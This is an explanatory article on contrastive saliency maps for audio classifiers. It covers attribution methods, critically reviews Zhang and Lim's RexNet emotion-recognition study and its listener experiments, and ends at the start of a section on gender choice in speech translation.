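# Contrastive saliency maps as explanations of audio models: what they show and how reliably people read them

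## How a saliency map of a sound is made, and what a contrast adds

A saliency map scores each part of an input by how much it drove a model's output. In a recording, the parts are stretches of time or small areas of a picture of the sound. Researchers compute these maps because neural networks perform too many small calculations for anyone to follow one by one. A contrastive saliency map marks only the parts that favoured one output, the target, over a named alternative, the foil. If a model labels a voice "angry", for example, a contrastive map can show what favoured that label over "happy", whereas an ordinary map marks whatever supported "angry".

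Most of the methods were first developed for images. Das and Hitzler (2026) write in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* that explanations of audio models still consist mainly of scores attached to pieces of the input. These scores can show where in a clip the evidence lies, but not what the model detected there, such as the wail of a siren or the attack of a drum.

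### From waveform to spectrogram

A digital recording is a list of numbers, each giving the strength of the signal at one instant. Speech is often recorded at 16,000 numbers per second, so a three-second clip holds 48,000. A plot of these numbers against time is called a waveform. It shows when a sound is loud but makes it hard to see which frequencies the sound contains. Many models therefore work from a spectrogram, a picture with time on one axis, frequency on the other, and energy shown as brightness.

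To make a spectrogram, software cuts the recording into short overlapping windows and splits each into its component frequencies with a Fourier transform. Each window becomes one column of the picture. *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process* (Zhang and Lim, 2021) used windows of 0.04 seconds and 128 frequency bands for a model that recognises emotion in speech. The window length is a compromise, because shorter windows place events more accurately in time but blur their frequency.

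A network can process a spectrogram as an image, but people find it harder to read than a photograph. An object in a photograph usually has an outline and sits in one place, whereas a single voice spreads over much of a spectrogram. The voice leaves stripes spaced according to its pitch, which depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. It also leaves broader bright bands at its formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels and vary between speakers. Other sounds in the room overlap with these patterns. *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice* (2024) points out that image research mostly deals with clearly defined target objects, so a viewer can check whether the map falls on the object. The paper's audio equivalent of such an object is an artificial burst of random noise with a known start and end.

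Zhang and Lim consider spectrograms too technical for lay users and even for experts outside engineering. *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023), a study of heart-murmur diagnosis, notes that clinicians are not trained to read them. One remedy is to add up the scores across all frequencies at each moment and show the totals as a coloured bar beneath the words. The bar is easier to read, but it no longer shows whether the model relied on a low hum or a high hiss.

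### How the scores are computed

Methods that compute these scores are called feature attribution methods. The simplest use gradients. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if one input value changed slightly, and a single backward pass through the network computes the gradients for every input value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows the weakness of this approach with a network that has one input. The output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 for larger inputs. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the input gets no credit. When a model is already certain about a clip, its output can be similarly flat around that clip.

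Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no evidence, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, collecting gradients on the way:

score of a part = (its value in the input − its value in the baseline) × (its average gradient along the line)

In the one-input network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path from the baseline to the input and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the input changes by 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. For images, a natural baseline is a black picture. For speech, *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) uses silence.

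Sundararajan and colleagues derive Integrated Gradients from a list of requirements, such as that two networks computing the same function must receive the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that every such argument fixes the type of method and the path in advance, which makes the derivation less conclusive than it may sound. These choices can change the scores. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one along the entire line. A rule from economics that averages over every order in which the inputs could change splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

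Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced for image networks in *Grad-CAM* (2016), works further inside the model. A convolutional network passes its input through layers of small pattern detectors, and each detector produces a grid showing where it found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last such layer, uses gradients to weight each one by how much it matters for the target, and adds them up. It sets negative totals to zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the target. The grids are small, 14 by 14 cells in one of the networks tested, and software stretches the result to the size of the input. On a spectrogram this produces smooth blobs. They can guide the eye to a region, as *Listen to Interpret* (2022) observes, but they are poor at separating one frequency at one moment from its neighbours.

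Perturbation methods change a model's input and measure the effect on its output, without using its internals. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), slid a grey square across a picture and recorded how the classifier's output changed. Feature ablation extends this to any part of any input by masking the part, running the model again and using the drop in the output as the score. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, mask one spoken word at a time. In one example, their model had to predict an action, an object and a location from the recording "Turn up the bedroom heat". Silencing "bedroom" lowered the probability of the correct location by 0.997, and silencing "up" lowered the probability of the correct action by 0.545.

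Masking one part at a time misses evidence that occurs twice. If a speaker repeats a word, silencing either copy may change nothing, so both score zero. LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), instead masks many random combinations of parts. It runs the model on each altered input and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, with the versions closest to the original influencing the fit most. The fitted weights are the scores. They describe the model's behaviour near this one input and may be wrong elsewhere, or even nearby if the parts interact in ways that a weighted sum cannot express. Scores for separate parts also cannot explain a decision that depends on a quality of the whole input. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", which the presence or absence of any one patch does not explain. Reverberation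 or a steady hiss poses the same problem in a recording.

Every perturbation method needs a rule for removing part of a sound. Pastor and colleagues set the samples of a word to zero, which leaves silence. Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, set segments of the spectrogram to zero, which can remove some frequencies at a given moment and leave the rest. But if the software has shifted the spectrogram's values so that their average is zero, a zero stands for average energy, not silence. Shen and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by converting a silent waveform into the model's input format. Even real silence is not neutral, because pauses carry information. In the acted recordings that Zhang and Lim used, sad speech contained a larger share of pauses than happy speech, so silencing a word could remove one cue to emotion and add another.

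### A clip with three regions

Suppose that a model gives the label "angry" to a short clip with probability 0.80. Region A is a high-pitched syllable, region B a drawn-out word and region C some faint background sound. Mask each in turn, restoring the others, and the probability of "angry" falls to 0.30 without A and to 0.75 without B, and stays at 0.80 without C. The scores are the drops:

- A: 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50
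- B: 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05
- C: 0.80 − 0.80 = 0.00

When the map is coloured by score, A is bright, B is faint and C does not show. If the probability had risen to 0.90 without C, C's score would have been −0.10, meaning that C had been pushing the model towards some other label. The three scores add up to 0.55. They need not add up to the original probability of 0.80, because each was measured separately with the other two regions still present.

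### Why this output rather than that one

The map of the clip answers the question "why angry?". Philosophers have long argued that people who ask why usually want something more specific. Peter Lipton's 1990 essay *Contrastive Explanation* starts from the view that we explain an event by giving its causes. But any event has many causes, and most of them would not strike a listener as an explanation. Lipton's later paper *Making a Difference* uses the example of a famine in India. A drought may explain why the famine came this year rather than in other years, while the government's failure to store food may explain why it struck India rather than other countries. Which cause explains the famine depends on the alternative it is compared with.

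In Lipton's own account, a contrastive explanation cites a cause that made the difference. A sprinter's use of steroids explains why he beat a rival who took none, but not why he beat a rival who also took them, even though the drug helped him just as much in both races.

Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) brought this argument to AI researchers. The argument is that explanations answer questions of the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is what happened and Q, the foil, is what the questioner had expected. One of the survey's examples is a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. To explain why a picture shows a spider rather than a beetle, it is enough to cite the eight legs, since beetles have six, without mentioning eyes or wings. That answer would be useless if the foil were an octopus, which also has eight legs.

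The survey reports that Van Bouwel and Weber object to the claim that every why-question has an implicit foil. They hold that people sometimes ask out of curiosity how a fact came about and want the unbroken chain of causes. The contrastive reading seems to fit better when a person is checking a surprising label, but then someone has to supply the foil. A program can use the model's second choice, but Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, argue that this may not be the alternative the person has in mind. If it isn't, the explanation doesn't answer the person's question.

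Applied to a saliency map, the argument says that evidence shared by target and foil should fade. In the recordings that Zhang and Lim used, angry and happy speech had similar average pitch, while angry speech was slower. A model may need to hear a high-pitched voice before it considers either label, and the pitch will then light up in an ordinary map for "angry" without separating the two. With invented probabilities for "happy", the clip could look like this:

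| Region masked | Probability of "angry" | Probability of "happy" | "Angry" divided by "happy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| A, high-pitched syllable | 0.30 | 0.04 | 7.5 |
| B, drawn-out word | 0.75 | 0.20 | 3.75 |
| C, background sound | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 |

Without A, the model loses confidence in both labels and shifts toward a third, such as "neutral", but its preference for "angry" over "happy" hardly changes. Without B, that preference falls by more than half. The ordinary map ranks A first, and a map of the contrast should rank B first. Whether it does depends on the formula. Some methods discount regions that also support the foil, some subtract one effect from the other, and some compare ratios. Subtraction would still rank A above B here. *CASE* (2025), a method for images, sets the strictest aim, which is to keep the features that support the target and drop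 any that also support an alternative. For a tiger shark contrasted with a great white, all the features the two sharks share should disappear from the map.

A contrastive map points to parts of the existing recording, while a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have produced a different output. A counterfactual might be a second recording, of the same speaker saying the same words faster, which the model labels "happy". Buçinca and colleagues note that researchers often conflate the two kinds of explanation, and that the distinction blurs when there are only two possible outputs. In that case, whatever counts against one label counts for the other. With eight emotions, a change that makes a clip less angry may make it sad, fearful or neutral.

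Zhang and Lim go further and call a plain difference between two maps naive. In their view, people who ask "why not happy?" want to know which features of the voice would have to differ, and by how much. Highlighting a word doesn't show whether it was too slow, too loud or too shrill. Counterfactual edits to the audio can also test properties that no single region contains, which a map of words or frequencies would miss. When Pastor and colleagues added background noise to the "bedroom heat" command, the probability of the correct location fell by 0.97 on average, while raising or lowering the pitch made almost no difference.

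### Faithful, reliable, helpful

People who call a saliency map good may mean different things. A map is faithful if it marks what the model depends on. Conti and colleagues distinguish this from plausibility, which is whether the map looks right to a person. A faithful map will look wrong to a person whenever the model uses evidence that the person would not. Reliability is a property of the method that produces the map. Shen and colleagues borrow the term from psychological measurement, where a reliable measurement gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions. Whether a map helps readers is a separate question that only an experiment with readers can answer.

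Researchers usually check faithfulness with a deletion test, in which they remove the highest-scoring parts of the input and measure how the model's output changes. If the map is faithful, the probability of the target should fall quickly. For a contrastive map, the more informative result is the flip rate, the share of cases in which deletion makes the model switch from target to foil.

Sundararajan and colleagues describe a weakness of this test for images. An image with parts deleted is unlike the network's training data, and the output may drop for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that would separate this effect from a fault in the model or in the attribution method. A comparison with random scores helps somewhat, because random deletion also produces unfamiliar inputs. On an emotion-recognition task, Pastor and colleagues found that silencing the words their method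 ranked highest lowered the probability of the predicted emotion by 0.51 on average, against 0.27 for words ranked at random. The gap suggests that the ranking carries information about the model, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the method had found those words by silencing them.

The three-region clip shows how the verdicts can differ. Suppose the faint sound in C is the hum of a recording device, most of the angry clips in the training data came from that device, and the model has learned to rely on the hum. A map that marks C is then faithful, and the deletion test will confirm this. But a listener who expects to see anger in the voice will find the map implausible and may learn nothing from it. A method that always marks the loudest moment, whatever the model does, is perfectly reliable because it returns the same map every time. Its map also looks convincing for angry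 speech, but it is false as an account of this model, which relies on the hum.

Ribeiro and colleagues found a real case of the first kind, in text. Their classifier sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94 per cent of the messages held back from training. LIME marked words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. The word "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to "Atheism". The map looked wrong because the model had learned a chance pattern in the training data, which was useful for a developer to know. A person who only wants help judging the next message gains much less from it. Zhang and Lim met this difficulty with sound. Deleting the regions that their maps marked lowered their model's accuracy, but the maps did not help listeners recognise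 emotions.

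## Recognising emotion in a voice: a contrastive map tested on listeners

The maps that failed to help listeners came from RexNet (Relatable Explanation Network), which Zhang and Lim presented at a human–computer interaction conference in 2022. RexNet labels the emotion in a voice and explains the label in three ways: a contrastive saliency map, a recording of the same speaker expressing a different emotion, and a short list of differences between the two voices, such as "higher loudness" or "fewer pauses". Zhang and Lim tried all three on the same task, so their results allow a comparison between the map and the other two explanations.

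The design comes from a theory of perception in cognitive psychology. According to the theory, people first select part of what reaches their senses, then organise it into cues, and then interpret the cues by comparing them with examples they remember or imagine. The map corresponds to the selected part, the list to the cues, and the recording to the example.

### Twenty-four actors and two sentences

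RexNet learned from RAVDESS, a collection of acted speech and song that Livingstone and Russo (2018) describe in *The Ryerson Audio-Visual Database of Emotional Speech and Song (RAVDESS)*. They auditioned 58 actors and kept 24, twelve men and twelve women. Each actor spoke two sentences, "Kids are talking by the door" and "Dogs are sitting by the door", in eight tones: neutral, calm, happy, sad, angry, fearful, surprised and disgusted. Both sentences have seven syllables and similarly familiar words, so only the voice conveys the emotion. The actors performed every emotion except neutral at two intensities, and were asked to bring on the feeling before they spoke. Livingstone and Russo included calm, which sounds much like neutral, because listeners sometimes hear a neutral voice as slightly negative.

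Zhang and Lim say the collection has 7,356 audio clips, but according to Livingstone and Russo that figure counts every file, including songs and silent videos. Major and Chatterjee (2026), in *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli*, count 1,440 spoken performances, 60 for each actor. RexNet therefore probably learned from far fewer distinct performances than its description suggests.

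Major and Chatterjee also measured how the emotions differ in sound. At normal intensity, pitch varied most in surprised sentences, and more in angry, disgusted and happy sentences than in calm, sad or fearful ones. Average pitch did not separate happy from angry sentences, for men or for women. A map of single moments is poorly suited to showing these properties, which belong to whole sentences. The actors also differed considerably. At normal intensity, the emotion and the other planned differences between recordings explained 51 per cent of the variation in average loudness. Also accounting for each actor's own way of expressing each emotion raised this to 85 per cent. A listener who knows how an actor sounds when happy and when calm therefore has an advantage in judging that actor's next clip.

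The base network treats the spectrogram of a three-second clip as a picture. Three blocks of convolutional layers detect patterns in it, and two further layers combine these patterns into a score for each emotion. Zhang and Lim trained it on 80 per cent of the recordings and tested it on the rest. It chose the right emotion 75.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

RexNet adds several parts to this network. The base network makes a first guess, and software computes a saliency map for that guess. RexNet then measures features of the voice, such as its range of pitch, in the moments the map marks, and compares them with the same features in a version of the clip with another emotion. A small additional network turns these differences, together with the base network's internal summary of the clip, into a final label. Training all the parts together raised the accuracy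 of the first guess to 79.5 per cent, while the final label was right 78.5 per cent of the time. A university news feature, NUS Computing's *Explainable AI gets more human-centric* (2022), presents the 75.7 per cent as the score of state-of-the-art techniques, but it is the score of Zhang and Lim's own base network. The map explains only the first guess, so when the later parts change the label, the map does not explain the final one.

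### Discounting whatever also supports the foil

The contrastive map starts from two Grad-CAM maps of the same clip, one for the target and one for the foil. For each small area of the spectrogram, Zhang and Lim compute

contrastive score = target score × (1 − foil score)

The term in brackets discounts an area's score according to how strongly the area supports the foil. It is 1 if the area gives the foil no support, which leaves the score unchanged, and 0 if the support is as strong as possible, which removes the area from the map.

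In this example, the target is "angry" and the foil is "happy". The table shows the results of the formula and of plain subtraction for four regions with invented scores.

| Region | Score for "angry" | Score for "happy" | Discounted score | Plain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pitched syllable | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.1 |
| Drawn-out word | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Opening of the sentence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0 |
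| Sharp breath | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.20 | 0.2 |

An ordinary map for "angry" would rank the high-pitched syllable first and the drawn-out word second. Discounting reverses this order because the syllable supports "happy" almost as well and so falls to 0.24, while the drawn-out word keeps 0.45. Subtraction also reverses the order, so this example gives no reason to prefer one formula to the other.

Subtraction and the discount formula give different results for the last two regions. The opening of the sentence supports both emotions equally, so it has no bearing on the choice between them. Subtraction gives it zero, but the discount formula leaves it at 0.25. That is higher than the sharp breath, which supports only "angry", and slightly higher than the high-pitched syllable, which leans towards "angry". Zhang and Lim intended something like this. They wanted areas that matter for every emotion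 to keep some of their importance, and they criticise earlier methods for simply subtracting one map from another. The drawback is that a moderately dark patch may mean either strong evidence shared by target and foil or weaker evidence for the target alone.

The formula also never produces a negative score, so a region that counts against "angry" in this comparison can still appear on the map as faint support for it. For example, a region with 0.5 for "angry" and 0.8 for "happy" would get −0.3 by subtraction, but discounting gives it 0.10.

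The discount also requires scores that run from 0 to 1, and raw Grad-CAM scores do not. A common remedy is to divide each map by its highest value, but then a foil to which the network gave almost no probability would still score 1 somewhere in the clip and erase the target's evidence there.

Zhang and Lim also define a total contrastive map, for the question "why angry rather than anything else?". It multiplies the target's score by the average discount factor across all the foils (seven, for a network that classifies eight emotions), which is the same as averaging the seven pairwise maps. Suppose the high-pitched syllable scores 0.7 for "happy" and 0.1 for each of the other six foils. The average discount factor is (0.3 + 6 × 0.9) ÷ 7, or about 0.81, and the syllable's total score is about 0.65, compared with 0.24 against "happy" alone. A region can therefore stay bright on the total map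 even when it fails to separate the target from its closest rival, which is often the alternative a listener has in mind.

The listeners in the experiments saw no spectrogram, only the coloured bar beneath the words.

### What the deletion test leaves open

In Zhang and Lim's deletion test, the network's accuracy fell by 14.9 percentage points with ordinary maps and by 13.7 with contrastive maps. When they tested a second version of RexNet, trained with real recordings instead of computer-generated ones, accuracy fell by 16.7 points with ordinary maps and by 16.3 with contrastive maps. They conclude that the marked areas are "somewhat important" to the network. They attribute the contrastive maps' slightly smaller effect to the discount, which removes areas that matter for all emotions.

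That explanation is plausible, but it means that a map scores better on this test if it keeps shared evidence. In the previous section's three-region clip, silencing the drawn-out word moved the model from "angry" towards "happy", so a contrastive map ought to find that word. However, accuracy measures only whether the label is still correct, not whether the model has moved towards the foil. A map that ignored the foil could therefore pass this test, and the ordinary map did slightly better in both versions of RexNet. Testing the contrast would require the flip rate, which researchers have since measured in speech translation.

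The difference between the two kinds of map is also only 1.2 percentage points, or three or four clips if the test set was a fifth of the 1,440 spoken performances. Zhang and Lim give no figure for random deletion, so part of the fall may come from damaging the audio at all, whichever parts are deleted.

### Example recordings and verbal cues

Zhang and Lim originally planned to generate the example recordings with StarGAN-VC, a voice-conversion network they trained to change the emotion of a clip while keeping the words and the speaker. The generated clips were too poor to use in the experiments with people. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 30.7 per cent of them and the right speaker in 60.2 per cent. Zhang and Lim instead used real RAVDESS recordings of the same actor speaking the same sentence with another emotion.

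The example is a real recording instead of a generated clip, so it shows how an actor performed. It can help a listener recognise the emotion even if the listener learns nothing about the network. A generated clip would have been the network's own version of the voice with a different emotion, so its differences from the original would have reflected what the network had learned.

The verbal cues describe six properties that psychologists have linked to emotion in the voice: shrillness (the share of energy at high frequencies), loudness, average pitch, range of pitch, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses. For each pair of emotions, Zhang and Lim tested statistically whether each property was higher, lower or similar across the recordings. Angry speech, for example, was slower, shriller and louder than happy speech, with a higher proportion of pauses and a similar range of pitch. RexNet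 learned to predict these relations for individual clips and was right 71.9 per cent of the time. A listener comparing an angry voice with a happy one could then read "higher shrillness" and "lower speed" in place of a coloured patch. The cues describe the differences but not where in the sentence they occur, which the bar was supposed to show.

### Fourteen people thinking aloud

Before measuring performance, Zhang and Lim studied how people used the explanations. They recruited 14 people, aged 21 to 40, through a university mailing list and spoke with each by audio call for 40 to 50 minutes. In each trial, the participant listened to a clip and named the emotion, then saw the system's prediction with some combination of explanations and could change their answer. Participants described their thoughts as they went. Each did three trials, for a total of 42 across four versions of the interface.

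Even without explanations, the participants already did much of what the explanations are meant to support. Some listened for a shrill or flat voice, and one compared the clip with an imagined neutral version. Several listened for changes of tone within the sentence, such as a questioning rise on the last word, which they took as a sign of surprise. RexNet has no cue for a rise or fall in tone, so the bar could in principle mark the last word but could not show that the voice had risen there.

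Most participants understood roughly what the bar was for, and one found that it agreed with her own judgement about which words mattered. Another misread the colour as showing "the fluctuation of tone", and another thought that the bar should highlight all the words. A fourth listened closely to the highlighted part, tried to work out the emotion from the intonation there, and decided that the highlighting was inaccurate. Zhang and Lim call this last case oversimplification, because the listener reasoned from one factor when several were involved. But a bar that darkens over one word encourages people to look for the answer in that word, whereas much of what separates the emotions in these recordings is the pace, loudness and pitch of the whole sentence.

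Participants also disliked highlights that ran across several words and the gaps between them. Zhang and Lim suggest rewarding maps that highlight words and penalising those that highlight spaces. This would make the bar look more sensible, but the network may have relied on the gaps, since the proportion of pauses is one of the six cues they list. If the penalty changed only the map, it would hide real evidence and make the map more plausible but less faithful. Retraining the network to ignore the gaps would avoid this, but could remove a useful cue.

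The example recordings were easier to use, but they did not always help. One participant compared a sad clip with neutral, sad and happy versions and still chose "neutral". Another found the neutral and calm examples too similar to tell apart. Several participants preferred the recordings to the verbal cues, which one person found too abstract to use for comparison.

### What the saliency group saw

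Zhang and Lim ran the larger experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They recruited 175 experienced workers and excluded 14 who finished without playing any of the clips. Each of the remaining 161 saw one of five versions of the interface: no explanation, the contrastive bar, example recordings, example recordings with verbal cues, or all three together.

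The tutorial described the bar beneath the transcript as an "importance indicator" that clarified why the system predicted one category instead of another. The instructions read, "Darker purple means the system thinks it's more important." To enter the study, participants had to use such a bar to pick the word that differed most when the voice was compared with "fearful", so all of them could read the colours at a basic level.

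In the main trials, participants in the saliency group could play the clip and look at the bar, which compared the voice with some other emotion. They could apparently change that emotion, because a sample page with all three explanations has the words "compared with" beside a menu set to "neutral", and one participant in the study complained about the highlighted moments for "fearful". The saliency group had no example recordings or verbal cues and, like everyone else in the main trials, were not told which emotion the system had predicted.

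RexNet's public demonstration, *Relatable Explanations*, first displays the predicted emotion, such as "happy", and then asks the visitor to choose another for comparison, such as "sad". The visitor can then use the bar to see why the network predicted "happy" rather than "sad". In the experiment, participants were not shown the predicted emotion. If the bar darkened over "talking" when the comparison emotion was "fearful", a listener learned that the network had found a difference from fear at that word, but not whether the difference pointed to anger, sadness or calm. Contrastive explanations are normally meant for people who already know the prediction and want to understand it. These participants had to work out the prediction themselves, and the explanation could give them very little help.

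The listeners with example recordings had a much better chance because they could hear the same actor say the same sentence in other tones and look for the closest match. One participant described narrowing down the possible emotions, playing the examples of those, and giving the highest rating to the best match. This is a sensible method because actors express the same emotion so differently, but it would work just as well without a neural network. The examples' advantage over the bar therefore comes partly from giving listeners more information about the right answer.

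### Labels, ratings and times

Each participant began with eight practice trials. In each, they labelled a clip unaided, labelled it again after seeing the explanation, and then learned the correct emotion. Sixteen main trials followed without feedback. Participants could spread 100 points over the eight emotions and "others" to show how likely each seemed. The main measure was the points given to the correct emotion. Scoring by whether the top-rated label was correct gave similar results.

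In the first step of the practice trials, listeners averaged 49.9 per cent correct without help. That is well above the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing among eight emotions, but it left plenty of room for an explanation to help. The statistical model accounted for each person's unaided skill, the emotion, the clip and the order of the trials. Because they made several comparisons, Zhang and Lim treated a difference as significant only if its p-value was below .005. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanation had no effect. They call p-values between .005 and the usual threshold of .05 marginal.

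| Explanation | Points on the correct emotion, compared with no explanation | Rated helpfulness, compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive bar | No improvement | Marginally higher (p = .0443) |
| Example recordings | Marginal improvement (p = .0160) | Higher |
| Example recordings and verbal cues | Improvement (p = .0007) | Higher |
| All three | No improvement | Higher |

Only the combination of examples and verbal cues produced a clear gain. People who had the bar as well showed no significant gain over those with no explanation, even though they rated the combination as helpful. Confidence did not differ between the groups. The time taken did not differ significantly either, although participants with all three explanations spent 26.1 seconds on a label and those with none spent 21.0 seconds.

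Participants' comments about the bar fit the lack of improvement. One found it "hard to analyze it by eye". Another said listening to the voice was enough. A third praised the bar for showing which part was the most important, but chose the wrong emotion. Among those who had all three explanations, nobody described using them together, and few mentioned the bar. One was unsure how to apply so much information. Zhang and Lim suspect that participants were overloaded with information. Lim told NUS Computing that combining explanations can help, but "you need to be careful in fine tuning it".

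### How much weight the null result can bear

If the five groups were of equal size, each had about 32 people, which is not many for detecting a modest benefit. Unaided scores had a standard deviation of 18.3 percentage points. If scores in the main trials varied as much, two groups of 32 would have to differ by about 13 points to pass the .005 threshold. The actual analysis was probably more sensitive, because it used many trials per person and adjusted for skill, but it could still easily have missed a gain of four or five points from the bar. The experiment makes a large benefit unlikely, but is compatible with a small benefit, none, or a small harm.

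Zhang and Lim write that adding the saliency bar "nullifies any benefits" of the examples and cues, but the p-values they report only compare each group with the group that had no explanation. Listeners given examples and cues did significantly better than that group, while listeners given all three explanations did not. This can happen even when the two groups given explanations perform almost alike, so showing that the bar did harm would take a direct comparison between them. Overload is still a reasonable guess at what happened.

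The experiment also had no group with an ordinary saliency map, so it cannot show whether the contrast affected how useful the bar was. The result applies to one design, a purple bar that showed no frequencies, was computed with a formula that keeps shared evidence, and appeared without the predicted label. From this result, Zhang and Lim conclude that saliency maps should be made more accurate and more meaningful or not be used. They acknowledge that Wang and Yin found the reverse in 2021, that feature attributions were more useful than counterfactual explanations. They suggest that the type of data may explain the disagreement. A score for a named column in a table already means something to the reader, unlike a score for a stretch of sound.

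### Why no one had an error to catch

Zhang and Lim chose only clips that the system had labelled correctly and explained coherently, so that they could compare types of explanation without the complication of misleading ones. They hid the system's label so that participants would have to use the explanation or their own ears. In a pilot study, participants had seen the label and decided whether to accept it. That is closer to how people would use such a system, but Zhang and Lim found that people might copy the label without studying the explanation.

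They describe the task as a test of simulatability, meaning how well a person can predict a model's output with the help of an explanation. But the model's predictions were all correct, so its output always matched the actor's emotion. A participant could therefore have scored well by recognising the emotion in the voice and ignoring the model, and the scores cannot distinguish this from understanding the model. Clips that the model got wrong would have distinguished the two, because a participant who understood the model would have predicted its mistakes.

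For the same reason, the study contains no evidence on whether the bar helps people notice errors. The copying in the pilot may be a sign of overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Researchers have studied overreliance more directly with images. Even if the bar does not help listeners name an emotion, it might help them check a label. If a system labelled a voice angry and the bar was darkest over a slammed door in the background, a listener would have a reason to doubt the label. RAVDESS was recorded in a professional studio, so it has few background sounds that a map could highlight.

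The choice of task may also have reduced the benefit of explanations in general. Zhang and Lim point out that most people are already skilled at hearing emotion and so need less help. They expect explanations to help more in analytical work such as diagnosing a fault from engine noise, where listeners cannot rely on everyday experience.

### Putting words to the highlights

Most of the fixes Zhang and Lim propose aim to give the highlighted moments a meaning. RexNet produces one list of cues for the whole clip. They suggest giving each highlight its own cues, so that one word might be labelled "louder than happy" and another "slower". They would also add rising and falling tone to the list, because their participants had listened for it. One participant complained that the real examples were all slightly far from the clip. Better voice conversion could replace them with closer, generated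 examples, leaving fewer irrelevant differences to distract the listener. Zhang and Lim also suggest training the explanations to agree with one another and with what users expect, which again could favour plausibility over faithfulness.

Nasr, Ren and Johnson (2025), in *Beyond Saliency*, have since built something close to the first of these repairs. Their software slides a 0.15-second window along an ordinary saliency map, one without a foil, and keeps the five windows with the highest total scores. It then measures loudness, pitch, shrillness and other properties of the voice in those windows. They tested it on CREMA-D, a collection of acted speech by 91 people. With a saliency method that traces the output back through the layers of the network, the selected windows in correctly recognised angry clips had an average loudness of 2.03 sones (a unit of perceived loudness), against 0.19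 in sad clips. With a masking method, the figures were 1.52 and 0.19.

These differences match what psychologists would expect of angry and sad voices, but the maps account for less of them than it may seem. Nasr and colleagues also compared the marked windows with the whole clip. In angry clips, the windows were only 0.43 sones louder than the clip, so most of the loudness gap between angry and sad speech would have appeared without any map. The average pitch in the marked windows of angry clips was lower than in the whole clip, although theory associates anger with high pitch.

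Very short windows also produce odd measurements. The average pitch in the marked parts of sad clips was 3.8 semitones above 27.5 hertz, far below any ordinary speaking voice. Many of those windows probably contained no voiced sound and were averaged in as zeros. If so, a caption reading "low pitch" would describe a pause or a consonant. Software that captions highlights will need to detect when a cue does not apply, or its captions will mislead people more than a coloured bar could.

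The most useful finding for catching errors is that the cues no longer fitted the emotions in clips the network got wrong. In these clips, the marked windows averaged 0.45 sones for "angry" and 0.43 for "sad". Nasr and colleagues argue that such implausible values can expose a faulty decision, but they did not test whether listeners notice the mismatch. To notice it, a person would first need to know how loud angry speech usually is.

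## Choosing a grammatical gender in speech translation: a map that isolates one choice

The English sentence "I was curious" doesn't indicate the speaker's gender. In Italian a man would say *curioso* and a woman *curiosa*, so a translation system has to choose, and often the voice is the only evidence. Conti and colleagues used this choice to test their method, which they describe as the first for making contrastive maps of speech-to-text models. The task has two advantages over emotion recognition. The foil is the other gendered form, so no one has to guess which alternative the reader has in mind. The two forms also differ only in gender, so we know a contrastive map should leave out everything the model needs to translate "curious" in either form.

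The sentences come from MuST-SHE, a collection of TED talks with translations into Spanish, French and Italian. For each word whose form depends on the speaker's gender, the collection gives the correct form and the wrong one. The speakers' genders come from how they describe themselves in their public profiles. Conti and colleagues kept only the words for which the model had written one of the two forms, and treated that form as the target whether or not it was correct.

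Their main model is a Transformer, a type of neural network, with 72 million adjustable parameters. Its encoder converts the spectrogram into an internal representation. Its decoder writes the translation piece by piece, using that representation and the pieces it has already written. Depending on the language, the model produced the right form for 77 to 81 per cent of the feminine words and 91 to 94 per cent of the masculine ones. A model that did not use the voice would write feminine forms about equally often for women and men who said similar things, so its two accuracies would add up to about 100 per cent. Here they add up to about 170, so the Transformer almost certainly uses something in the sound.

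Conti and colleagues also tested models with a different encoder, the Conformer. These models translate better overall but are worse at gender, getting 39 to 50 per cent of feminine words right and 73 to 77 per cent of masculine ones. For each model, the two percentages add up to between 116 and 122, so the Conformers seem to make much less use of the voice.

### Masking a spectrogram 20,000 times

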